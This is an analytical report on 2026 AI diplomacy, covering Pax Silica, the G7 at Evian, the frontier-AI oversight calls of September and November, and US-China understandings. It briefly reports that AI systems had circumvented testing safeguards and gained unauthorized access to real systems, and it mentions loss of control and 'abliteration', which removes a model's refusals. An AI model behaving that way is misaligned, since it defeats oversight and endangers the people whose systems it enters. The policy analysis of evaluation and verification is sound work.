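Pax Silica is named for the Latin word for peace and the mineral from which chipmakers get silicon. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, signed its founding declaration with representatives of Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Britain, according to Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* counts eleven signatories, probably including governments that joined over the following months, as India did. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports that by June 25, 2026, membership had reached 20 countries and the EU, with Germany, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United Arab Emirates among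 the members.

The *Pax Silica Declaration* encourages partnerships on every layer of AI technology, from minerals and energy through chips and data centers to frontier models. Its members want to depend less on unreliable suppliers and to protect investors from overcapacity and dumping. Western governments usually make these complaints about China, which the text does not name. Members also plan to strengthen "investment security", a term that usually means screening foreign investors in sensitive industries.

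The members mostly "recognize", "believe" and "seek", verbs as mild as those in the summit texts. The text has no deadline, no secretariat and no procedure for reporting or inspection. Its most valuable promise to a prospective member is that the signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. A government that tries to provide access and fails has still kept that promise, and nobody defined a trusted partner or said who decides which countries qualify.

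A member gains a claim on American goodwill and perhaps some money. In March 2026 the State Department announced plans to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times, a small outlet that follows federal agencies, could not establish how much of this Congress had appropriated or the department had spent (*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee has since called on the department to produce a strategy that covers Pax Silica.

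Members give up no legal powers, but they are expected to bring their export rules, investment screening and choice of suppliers closer to Washington's. That could be costly for a country that trades heavily with China. According to a Carnegie Endowment analysis (2026), some observers see Pax Silica as a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. A country in such a club would have to help restrict supply when asked. A more immediate worry in the Philippines has been that a planned Pax Silica industrial hub would erode the country's jurisdiction over its own territory. Seth (2026), in *Philippines, sovereignty, Pax Silica Industrial Hub*, reported that Helberg had to respond to suggestions that it would.

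### A wider text on regulation

At the second Pax Silica summit, in Washington in June 2026, the United States got 35 countries to back a statement on AI policy. Helberg explained the purpose in IANS's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026): "Governments should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction." He called Pax Silica "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy".

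In the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, governments "support the adoption of policies and frameworks that advance technological innovation" and "aim to champion a pro-growth regulatory environment", but they do not promise to repeal or avoid any rule. A government with a demanding AI law could sign and argue that its law promotes innovation by making people trust the technology. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarizes the commitment as pro-growth policies over strict regulation, which is stronger than the statement's wording.

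The title and much of the content come from the statement that the United States and India issued in February. The version with 35 signatories omits the earlier language about "the paralysis of fear". As in New Delhi, having more signatories seems to have led to milder wording.

One passage directly serves American exporters. The signatories "will also explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack" to other countries. The stack is the full package of chips, networks, models and applications.

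### The San Francisco Declaration

*The San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity* was the most security-minded text the State Department published that year. The seven founders of Pax Silica signed it on November 15, 2026, together with India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. These ten were fewer than half of the June membership. 金融界's *美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》* (2026), an AI-generated item on a Chinese financial site, said that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign within the week, but this is weak evidence for counting them as signatories.

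The signatories agreed to protect two kinds of asset, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), which carries an Indian news agency's summary of the department's release:

- *Sensitive technologies* are goods, software, materials, knowledge and manufacturing capabilities that AI supply chains need, and whose theft or illicit transfer could give a hostile actor a significant military, intelligence or economic advantage.
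- *Critical infrastructure* covers ports, transport, communications, energy networks and the digital platforms that coordinate them. The signatories were concerned about hostile control and leaks of data as well as physical disruption.

These definitions cover much more than advanced chips. An engineer's knowledge could fall under the first, and a port crane with foreign software under the second. The declaration provides a common framework for identifying such assets. Without one, governments could classify different things as sensitive, which would leave gaps between their export controls.

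The ten governments also proposed five working groups, on policies that favor innovation, AI adoption across the economy, supply-chain cooperation, secure supply-chain hubs, and security and resilience. The release calls the technology "Super Intelligence", but Pax Silica already covered the same chips, cables and ports.

The State Department said the declaration turned shared principles into "a working partnership with a common baseline". The declaration apparently contains no duty to inspect, to report or to penalize a member. The Times of Oman summary mentions none, and Bureaucracy Times writes that the text leaves open how governments will carry out the commitments and how Congress and the public could judge the results. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that the declaration brings no immediate trade restrictions.

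The signatories called for stronger enforcement of their own national laws against outsiders who want the technology. If Singapore failed to stop a smuggler, for example, the other nine would have grounds to complain under the declaration but no agreed way to investigate. The working groups could agree on one later.

A related project does involve verification, but only of cargo. In June Helberg announced Pax Pass, a system that would start in Panama and speed up shipments of valuable AI products after checking them. In August the State Department invited bids for the Silicon Highway, which seems to be the same project or a closely related one, and closed applications after eight days. The system would verify shipments cryptographically, combine manifests with customs declarations and use AI to select risky cargo for inspection. Bureaucracy Times reports that each award is capped at $50 million,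 but as of November 17 it had not been able to confirm any winners. Such a system could help show that a crate of chips reached the destination on its papers, but not whether a member government was keeping its promises on investment screening or supplier choice.

### What the G7 agreed at Evian

The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from June 15 to 17, 2026, just after the United States had shown how abruptly it could cut off access to American AI. Anthropic had released two powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9. Three days later the American government ordered it to suspend them on national security grounds, and the company shut them down worldwide without notice (Bitter, 2026, *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*).

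Accounts of the order differ. *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026) describes an executive order that barred other countries from America's latest AI models and technology in general. *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026), a Reuters report carried by techpartner.news, says President Trump told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models. The narrower account is more likely to be right because it matches the company's own explanation in the Danish report *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (B.T., 2026).

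At Evian, the G7 leaders discussed getting around the block by giving a limited number of "trusted partners" access to American frontier models, according to sources cited in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026). The partners could be countries or companies, and they would use the models to strengthen their cyber defenses against rivals such as China. Access is attractive because Mythos finds flaws in computer code, so a bank that has the model can repair its flaws before an attacker finds them.

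The official documents show that the G7 leaders adopted a joint paragraph on AI but no AI declaration, a point that press reports left unclear. At his press conference, President Macron listed nine statements that the leaders had adopted unanimously (Macron, 2026, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*). They cover subjects such as cancer, migrant smuggling, critical minerals and children's safety online, and none is a general text on AI. The "joint statement" in the Reuters report is the economic one, the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026).

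Under the growth statement's paragraph on frontier AI, finance ministers and central bank governors are to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks, a G7 group of cyber experts is to share more information "as appropriate", and cybersecurity agencies should talk more to the existing G7 groups. The statement does not mention trusted partners or access to models.

Bitter also quotes a unanimous agreement at Evian on "impartial evaluations" and common standards for assessing AI models. That would be a more important promise, but the growth statement does not contain those words. They may come from the text on children's safety, because the same sentence refers to "algorithmic systems", a common term for the software that recommends videos and posts.

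President Trump accepted the paragraph along with the rest of a statement in which the leaders "reaffirm our commitment to multilateral cooperation". His administration had reportedly objected to an emphasis on multilateralism in Paris sixteen months earlier. It evidently minded the word less in a G7 statement with no UN body attached.

Macron said the leaders had also agreed to build a platform where democracies could discuss the risks of frontier models and set common standards, and that ministers would finalize it in September. No joint text records this agreement. The G7 digital ministers met online on October 20 and issued a chair's statement on AI security. According to *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明* (春夏冬, 2026), a specialist high-level group was still only an option at that point, which suggests that four months of talks had not settled the platform's form.

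Unlike the other forums, the G7 has a group of outside researchers who score how well members keep their summit promises. Kirton, one of those researchers, reports average compliance of 91% with the digital commitments of the 2025 summit, and 84% for the United States. High scores are easier to get when the commitment is to hold a discussion, as it is in most of the Evian paragraph.

### How access becomes leverage

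The American advantage starts with control of supply. American companies design most of the chips that train advanced models, and they build many of the strongest models. The Commerce Department can require a license to export the chips, including some made abroad with American technology. Other governments want the chips and models for economic growth and, since Mythos, for cyber defense. Washington can therefore ask for alignment on security before it grants access, and restrict access again if it loses confidence in a partner.

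The United States restricts access to its technology through export controls. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups, with few limits on chips for close allies and caps for most others. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, days before companies had to comply, and preferred to negotiate with countries individually. In November 2025, for instance, the Commerce Department allowed G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. The department can enforce these conditions by withholding or revoking a license. The licenses therefore contain the binding terms of access, while the declarations set out the political relationship.

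The inducement is the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025 to promote packages in which American companies jointly offer chips, data systems, models, security and applications. In New Delhi, Kratsios extended the program by offering to include partners' own AI companies and to help with financing. The White House said the financing would come from a fund the Treasury is starting at the World Bank and from new programs at the Export-Import Bank and the Development Finance Corporation, which lends for projects in poorer countries. A country that buys a package gets capital and a role for its own industry, but its public services may then run on American systems that would be expensive to replace.

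The order to Anthropic added a third instrument, cutting off foreign users' access to AI models. A company that runs its model on its own servers can do this within hours. Chip controls work slowly, because a country keeps the chips it has already bought.

Governments did not have to sign an American declaration to get access, however, and signing did not guarantee it. Humain got its license before Pax Silica existed, and Saudi Arabia was not a member in June 2026. Britain and Japan were parties to a mutual promise to try to share the full stack, but their users lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 exactly six months later. The declarations look more like a way to show alignment, which may help a government in the separate negotiation over licenses.

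The partners also have leverage over the United States. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea produce most of those chips and the memory used with them. Helberg himself argues that the coalition is needed because design, equipment and ports may all be in different countries. The United States needs these partners' help to keep technology from China, so it cannot simply dictate terms to them.

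### The complaint about dependence

The suspension of the two models turned Europe's general worry about depending on the United States into a specific one. Bitter writes that the other G7 members had come to see this dependence as a liability. As evidence, he points to the guest list at Evian, which included the heads of leading AI companies from every G7 country as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (Rose, 2026) reports that Chancellor Friedrich Merz said Europe needed to catch up on technology. *G7 AI talks reveal trust gap behind US model power* (Li, 2026) extends the concern to regulation. It says that the companies asked democracies for global rules on frontier AI, but that American strategic interests increasingly shape those rules.

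American officials reply that restriction is the exception. Helberg's June speech was about opportunity, and the "sovereignty" that Kratsios had offered in New Delhi meant keeping data at home. Local storage addresses the fear of foreign surveillance better than the fear of being cut off. A hospital in Lyon that stores its records in France would still lose its software if Washington ordered the supplier to stop providing it.

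The security argument for the order is stronger. A model that finds flaws in code can help attackers as well as defenders, and any government whose companies had built one would hesitate to let everyone use it. Macron made a similar point when he said that frontier models must not fall into the hands of authoritarian regimes. He objected to a lack of cooperation between democracies, which a trusted-partner scheme with published criteria would largely address. Without such criteria, partners would still depend on the judgment of whichever administration was in office.

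Beijing used the opening to offer an alternative. On the last day of the summit, *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) reported that China's top diplomat had called for a global organization for AI cooperation. After the San Francisco signing, 金融界 quoted Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, criticizing closed and exclusive "small circles". China's offer of free AI is aimed at countries that can't expect to be anyone's trusted partner, and it weakens American leverage over them if the free models are good enough for their needs.

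European governments are also trying to build their own technology. The European Commission has proposed laws to support domestic cloud, AI and chip companies, and plans for large computing centers that it calls "gigafactories". Critics told Reuters that Europe remains years behind. At the Evian lunch, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, therefore asked for access to American technology rather than independence from it. She praised American efforts to make AI companies release powerful models responsibly, and argued that both sides would benefit if Europeans used the best ones.

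## The autumn 2026 calls for outside oversight

At the G7 summit in Evian in June 2026, Ursula von der Leyen asked for European access to American AI models. Three months later she joined leaders and ministers from 20 countries in asking that independent experts test such models before release. Their Call for Control of Frontier AI Models and the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 9 are closer to requests for verification than the earlier declarations on civilian AI were. The United States signed neither, although several of its leading AI companies signed the Paris Call.

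### The Norwegian and Finnish initiative

In early September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher who leads a team at Anthropic, warned on X about the speed of AI development. The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, was struck that such warnings came from inside the industry. He said in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) that the government would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. He was already in close contact with colleagues abroad and planned to discuss AI at the UN General Assembly.

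Støre and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, published the Call on September 21. It had 22 signatories from 20 countries, according to a release from Stubb's office (Tasavallan presidentti, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). They included von der Leyen, who signed as president of the European Commission, and both the president and the prime minister of Finland. The countries included Germany, Canada, Spain, the Netherlands, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and Türkiye. A day later the Dutch government published a version with 21 countries and the Commission (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026), so one more government had apparently joined.

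Several of these governments are also technology partners of the United States. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, for example, belong to Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration in November. They evidently saw no conflict between working with Washington on supply chains and asking for international oversight of AI models.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign at launch. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* found France's absence especially conspicuous but warned against reading it as opposition, since the French minister for AI had not commented. Events supported the warning seven weeks later, when France hosted its own call, which cited the September one as groundwork. That same week, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency.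 That may be why Britain did not sign another government's text, though nobody has confirmed it.

### Three requests

The leaders began with recent events in which, they wrote, AI systems had circumvented testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to real-world systems. The full text, in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), contains one request each for companies, governments and UN members.

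Under the Call, companies should develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and qualified evaluators should have "sufficient access to assess risks". The Call does not specify how much access is sufficient, though access determines how much an evaluator can learn. For example, someone who can only type questions into the finished product can't see how the model behaves without its safeguards. Only a government can make testing mandatory for every company, but the leaders addressed this request to the companies and did not promise to legislate.

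The leaders called on governments and regional organizations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. That access matters to signatories such as Kenya and Moldova, which have no testing institute like Britain's or America's. The leaders did not define a serious incident or say who should receive the reports.

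The Call's boldest request is to UN members. It asks them to build on existing mechanisms and consider a new international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". Ministers in Seoul planned in 2024 to define these thresholds, which are levels of AI ability, but missed their target date. The Call adds a consequence for crossing a threshold, a meeting of governments, but doesn't say where any threshold lies.

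"Enable verification" could mean sending inspectors into data centers, or merely publishing test methods and approving evaluators. In Stanciuc's summary, the new body would "verify compliance", which is stronger than the original wording. And UN members would only explore the idea. Still, among the civilian declarations that the United States had considered, no earlier one linked an international body, verification and thresholds in one sentence.

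The proposal had support in the industry. Hallas (2026) noted in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* that the proposal resembled a global body Anthropic had proposed.

### Washington's answer

President Trump responded the next day, at least to the general idea. He rejected "globalist" control of AI and said the United States would keep racing to become the undisputed leader in the technology (Datoc, 2026, *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*). That week he also called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". On September 29 he met the heads of most of the large American AI companies, some of whom had said they wanted to slow development to avoid losing control. *Trump avviser KI-samarbeid* (Gillund, 2026) reports that he ruled out both a slowdown and safety cooperation with China after the meeting.

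The administration already held this position in February, when Michael Kratsios rejected global governance of AI in New Delhi. SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes his reason, that AI cannot bring a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control". The reported remarks are about control in general, so they don't show what the administration thinks of the Call's more modest requests, such as shared incident reports.

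Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, argued that the White House and its allies were isolated in wanting AI to accelerate without government ground rules, and contrasted Trump even with the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) likewise described China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN. The two governments differ more in what they say than in what they have signed, since China did not join the Call either.

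The administration is open to testing models before release. In early June it issued an executive order under which AI companies voluntarily give the government access to frontier models 30 days before releasing them. CEPA, a Washington think tank on transatlantic policy, writes that officials first considered mandatory government checks, then dropped them. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, considers the result a de facto licensing regime. It says the president decides which standards new models must meet, who gets early access and when companies may release the models, in near-total secrecy and without explicit authority from Congress.

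The two descriptions can be reconciled. A company may be formally free to decline the 30-day review, but few would want to do so after the government forced Anthropic to suspend two models that June.

American testing has also moved closer to the president. On November 8, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center, apparently the renamed successor of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. If the White House supervises the testers, it may learn a great deal about a model, but a government in Oslo or Nairobi will learn only what Washington chooses to share. The Call asked for independent evaluators for this reason. The disagreement is therefore more about who examines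 frontier models and who sees the results than about whether anyone should examine them.

### The Paris Call and its signatories

President Macron convened about fifty people on November 9, including heads of government, researchers and company executives. Some met at the Élysée Palace and others joined by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call, which is unrelated to the statement that the United States refused to sign at the Paris summit of February 2025, although Macron hosted both meetings.

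The list of signatories changed within a day. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated November 9, names six countries, ten companies and four civil-society organizations, and notes that the list is still growing. The latest official list, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dates from November 10 and has nine countries and nine companies:

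- *Countries:* Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.
- *Companies:* OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Mistral AI, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Synthesia and Domyn.

The additions are Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain. Japan's Sakana AI is on the Canadian list but not the Dutch one, and neither government explains why. The Dutch list also omits the civil-society groups, including LawZero, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's safety organization. Only five of the countries behind the September call signed in Paris. Germany and Spain did not, but their absence shows little because it isn't known whom Macron invited.

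The two calls cover much of the same ground, but the Paris wording is mostly softer.

| Subject | Call for Control, September | Paris Call, November |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Mandatory | Not mentioned separately; safety standards apply "across the model lifecycle" |
| Outside evaluators | "Sufficient access to assess risks" | Developers support them "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
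| Incident reports | Governments should share them | Signatories "recognize the value" of sharing them |
| New international body | UN members should explore one | Signatories will explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help |
| Verification | A task for the possible body | An urgent aim, with no procedure |
| Capability thresholds | Crossing one brings states together | None |
| Deadlines | None | None |

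The Paris text mentions verification once, in the preamble, where the signatories agree on the urgency of "tangible and immediate results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". Both the Dutch version and the host's own, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), use this wording. The Canadian version of the sentence omits verification. It isn't clear which wording came first, but leaving the word out affects nothing else in the text, so it has little role there.

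### Three commitments

The signatories first commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They emphasize misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, along with the risk that people lose control of a model. They also give a role to the international network of testing institutes, which the American center helped to found. Their most concrete commitment is to publish the "non-sensitive findings of our evaluations" in a standard format, alongside a public repository that could hold test protocols and results. A standard format would let outsiders compare companies for the first time. But the signatories do not say who decides what is sensitive, and companies that publish their own findings are reporting results that no one else has verified. The repository would come closer to verification if it held enough detail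 for someone else to repeat a test.

The second commitment concerns responsibility. It begins by saying that signatories will ensure "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognized. The authorities are to oversee compliance, and competent outsiders are to provide "independent third-party evaluation". Taken alone, this opening would promise outside testing with no exceptions.

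The paragraph for developers undoes much of this. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks and, "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators. The same sentence adds the qualification "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets outsiders test some models for a few weeks could carry on as before. A company that considers a model low-risk could refuse, and no one else has the right to decide that the refusal was inappropriate.

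Developers accept one duty with fewer conditions, which is to implement mechanisms to shut down models "within their control", including during training and internal use. A model can cause harm inside a company before any customer sees it, and a rule about testing before release would miss that. The limit to models within their control is unavoidable for companies such as Mistral, because anyone can download the weights (the numbers that make a model work) of some of their models. The signatories acknowledge the risk of "abliteration", a technique that alters a downloaded model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, but they promise no particular remedy and want to preserve the benefits of open models. No one is responsible for checking that a shutdown mechanism works.

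The rest of the second commitment is looser. Developers are "committed to working on" a governance structure with independent oversight, and governments "recognize the need" for laws that clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage.

The third commitment is to share information and give early warning. The signatories call rapid alert systems essential. They see value in classifying incidents in the same way and in sharing news of serious cyber incidents, losses of control and signs that serious harm may follow. They leave for later whether this needs a new mechanism and what it would cover. Governments make one firm promise, to offer confidential channels through which employees can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. Anyone can check in a year's time whether France or Bahrain has set one up. Such channels could also help with verification,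 because an employee can contradict a company's report from first-hand knowledge. However, most OpenAI and Anthropic staff work in the United States, whose government has made no such promise.

### "Lacks teeth"

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. Stanciuc also noted the absence of shared risk limits, which would be levels of danger at which every developer has to stop. Neither the French government nor the companies appear to have publicly answered the criticism.

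In his account of the day, Macron wrote that he had obtained commitments "from everyone", including on better independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models. The text is weaker, because it limits independent evaluation to what is appropriate and publication to what is not sensitive. At least one prominent participant, the American treasury secretary, signed nothing.

CeSIA's verdict fits the text well. The Paris Call is even weaker on limits than the Seoul pledges of 2024, in which each company at least agreed to set its own. The Paris signatories cite those pledges as groundwork but do not turn the separate limits into a common one. They went further on outside scrutiny, accepting a qualified duty to support it, whereas the Seoul pledges let a company leave outsiders out of its assessments altogether. The common framework they promised could eventually include shared limits,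 but it has no deadline.

### Companies without their government

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris discussions, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft joined by video. Those three companies and Hugging Face signed, so four of the nine companies on the latest list are American. Google and Meta did not sign, and no Chinese company is on the list.

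Bessent's presence has plausible explanations. In June, the G7 leaders had asked finance ministers to discuss the opportunities and risks of frontier AI, and the models' ability to find flaws in software is an obvious danger to banks. Taking part let him hear what allies and American companies were about to promise without committing the United States to any of it. Washington has given no public reason for not signing. The text, which came seven weeks after Trump had rejected global control, welcomes the September call, which proposed a UN-linked institution. Endorsing that would have been awkward for his treasury secretary.

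The companies had fewer obstacles to signing. They need no government's permission to make a voluntary pledge, and this one largely lets them keep their existing arrangements. Some, including Anthropic, which proposed a global body, also wanted international rules, and the text includes a promise to developers of "legal certainty for their economic development". Amodei had appeared at a press conference with Trump after the September meeting, and Gillund's newspaper reported that Amodei agreed the United States could not slow AI development. He could sign in Paris without contradicting that, because the Paris Call contains no request to slow down.

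There was a precedent in Seoul, where China's Zhipu joined the company commitments while the Chinese government stayed off the ministers' list. A company's signature can be worth more than its government's in two ways, since the company runs the models and can open them to evaluators itself, and its signature doesn't lapse when a new president takes office.

But the Paris Call relies on "competent national authorities" to set standards and oversee compliance, and for OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft that mainly means the American government. France or Britain can set conditions for products sold on its own market, but neither can send an inspector into a laboratory in San Francisco. Washington could also stop a company from keeping its commitments. If OpenAI wanted to show an unreleased model to British evaluators and the White House objected, as it did to foreign users of Anthropic's models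 in June, the company would probably have to obey. It could then point out that the Paris Call's request for outside evaluation applies only where appropriate.

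## The 2026 understandings between Washington and Beijing

The Trump administration reached understandings on AI with China, its main rival, while staying out of both autumn calls for outside oversight of AI. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a communication channel for incidents. After a second meeting in November, American officials said that Presidents Trump and Xi had also agreed on "minimum guardrails" and on keeping humans involved in military decisions. None of these understandings is a declaration with a list of signatories, and some are better documented in writing than others.

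| Understanding | American record | Chinese record |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, November 2024 | White House summary | Official summary |
| Dialogue on AI, September 2026 | White House fact sheet | Official list of outcomes |
| Channel for AI incidents, September 2026 | White House fact sheet | Official list of outcomes |
| "Minimum guardrails", November 2026 | Trump's remarks to NBC | Absent from the state news agency's account |
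| Humans in military decisions, November 2026 | Treasury Secretary Bessent's remarks to CNBC | Absent from the state news agency's account |

### The nuclear statement of 2024

President Biden met Xi in Lima on November 16, 2024, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and that both countries should develop military AI prudently. Each government recorded this in its own summary of the meeting rather than in a signed joint document. The summaries' wording matches closely, which makes it hard for either government to deny having accepted it.

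The statement covered only the decision, not the systems that inform it, and it included no follow-up. The two governments had held official talks on AI before the 2026 dialogue, in Geneva in May 2024, but those talks ended without a joint statement.

### What the two governments wrote in September

Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). When Xi came to Washington in September, Trump did not expect guardrails this time either. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reported that he wanted to leave the technology as it was and said this was "China's position also". But Xi called for safeguards and human control at the same summit, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

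The visit produced more than Trump had predicted. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the nearly identical passages on AI that each government released. The two countries would set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", hold the next exchange by November (in the Chinese version, in November), and establish "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

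The two governments' accounts differ mainly in what they call the technology. The White House wrote "Super Intelligence (SI)", Trump's term for AI in general, not just systems that surpass humans. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use this term. The Chinese government nevertheless wrote "AI" in its own text, which is a small reason for caution when only the American side reports an agreement.

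Press reports compared the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. If an AI agent run by an American company broke into a Chinese power grid by accident, for example, Washington could use the channel to explain what had happened before Beijing treated it as an attack. But the two releases do not define an incident, name an office on either side or require anyone to call. Either side could also decline a call. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined one from his American counterpart.

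The Chinese list in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) adds that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The memorandum would give them a written procedure, although the list does not connect it with AI.

Trump has also said he does not want to work with Xi on governing AI, because it would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. On September 29, a Chinese spokesperson said Beijing was willing to continue the exchanges, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The two positions are compatible, since the governments can exchange views without governing AI together.

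### What officials said after Shenzhen

The presidents met again for an hour on November 19 in Shenzhen, where China was hosting APEC. Trump then told NBC that they both favored at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). That sounds more like a shared opinion than an agreement. A guardrail could be a test before release, a ban on certain uses or a way to shut a model down, and each would affect companies very differently.

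Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific on CNBC the next day, but he gave more than one version of the military understanding. According to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin without a human.

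A rule about "any" military decision would forbid warships' guns from firing automatically at incoming missiles, which they can do because a crew may have only seconds to react. A rule about "major" operations would allow this, along with small attacks that software started by itself. "Involved" is also weaker than the "control" of 2024, because an officer who approves a list of targets in a few seconds, with no time to examine it, is still involved. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work, which includes how either could check it.

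The Chinese account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) omits guardrails and military decisions. It reports Xi saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but this is Xi's proposal rather than an agreement between the two men. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry's version also has Trump calling for cooperation on super intelligence but describes no specific safety mechanism.

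Bessent may still be right despite Beijing's silence. Xi's phrase about human control is broad enough to cover military use, and he had accepted a similar principle with Biden. But the Chinese government, which published the principle in 2024, did not publish it in 2026. The leaders were not avoiding written agreements that day. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also met in Shenzhen and announced agreements on energy and nuclear risks, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026). Most likely, Trump and Xi agreed on a principle in conversation and left its wording to be settled later, if at all.

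### Trump's rejection of global rules on the same day

At the APEC leaders' meeting, also on November 19, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. EconoTimes reported that he acknowledged the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management, but BigGo Finance reported that he added he would not allow strong rules meant to suppress it. Xi wants international rules as well as talks with Washington. In July, he called for shared governance rules and technical standards at the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

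Trump's two positions are consistent if he thinks of guardrails as limits that each government sets for itself while its rival does the same. His officials at the UN and in New Delhi have objected mostly to an international body, which such limits don't need. A less generous explanation is that he said different things to NBC and to the APEC leaders. Without an agreed text, nobody can show which remark describes American policy.

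### The trade agenda

These meetings dealt more with trade than with AI. Under the truce of November 2025, the United States removed ten percentage points of tariffs on Chinese goods and suspended further increases for a year, while China ended its investigations of American chip companies (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations*, 2025). The Supreme Court's February 2026 ruling against emergency tariffs did not end the truce.

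| Meeting | Trade and chips | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May 2026 | Agreement to set up a Board of Trade | Talks on guardrails, with nothing signed |
| Washington, September 2026 | Two-month extension of the truce; a plan to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of goods each way | Dialogue and incident channel, in writing |
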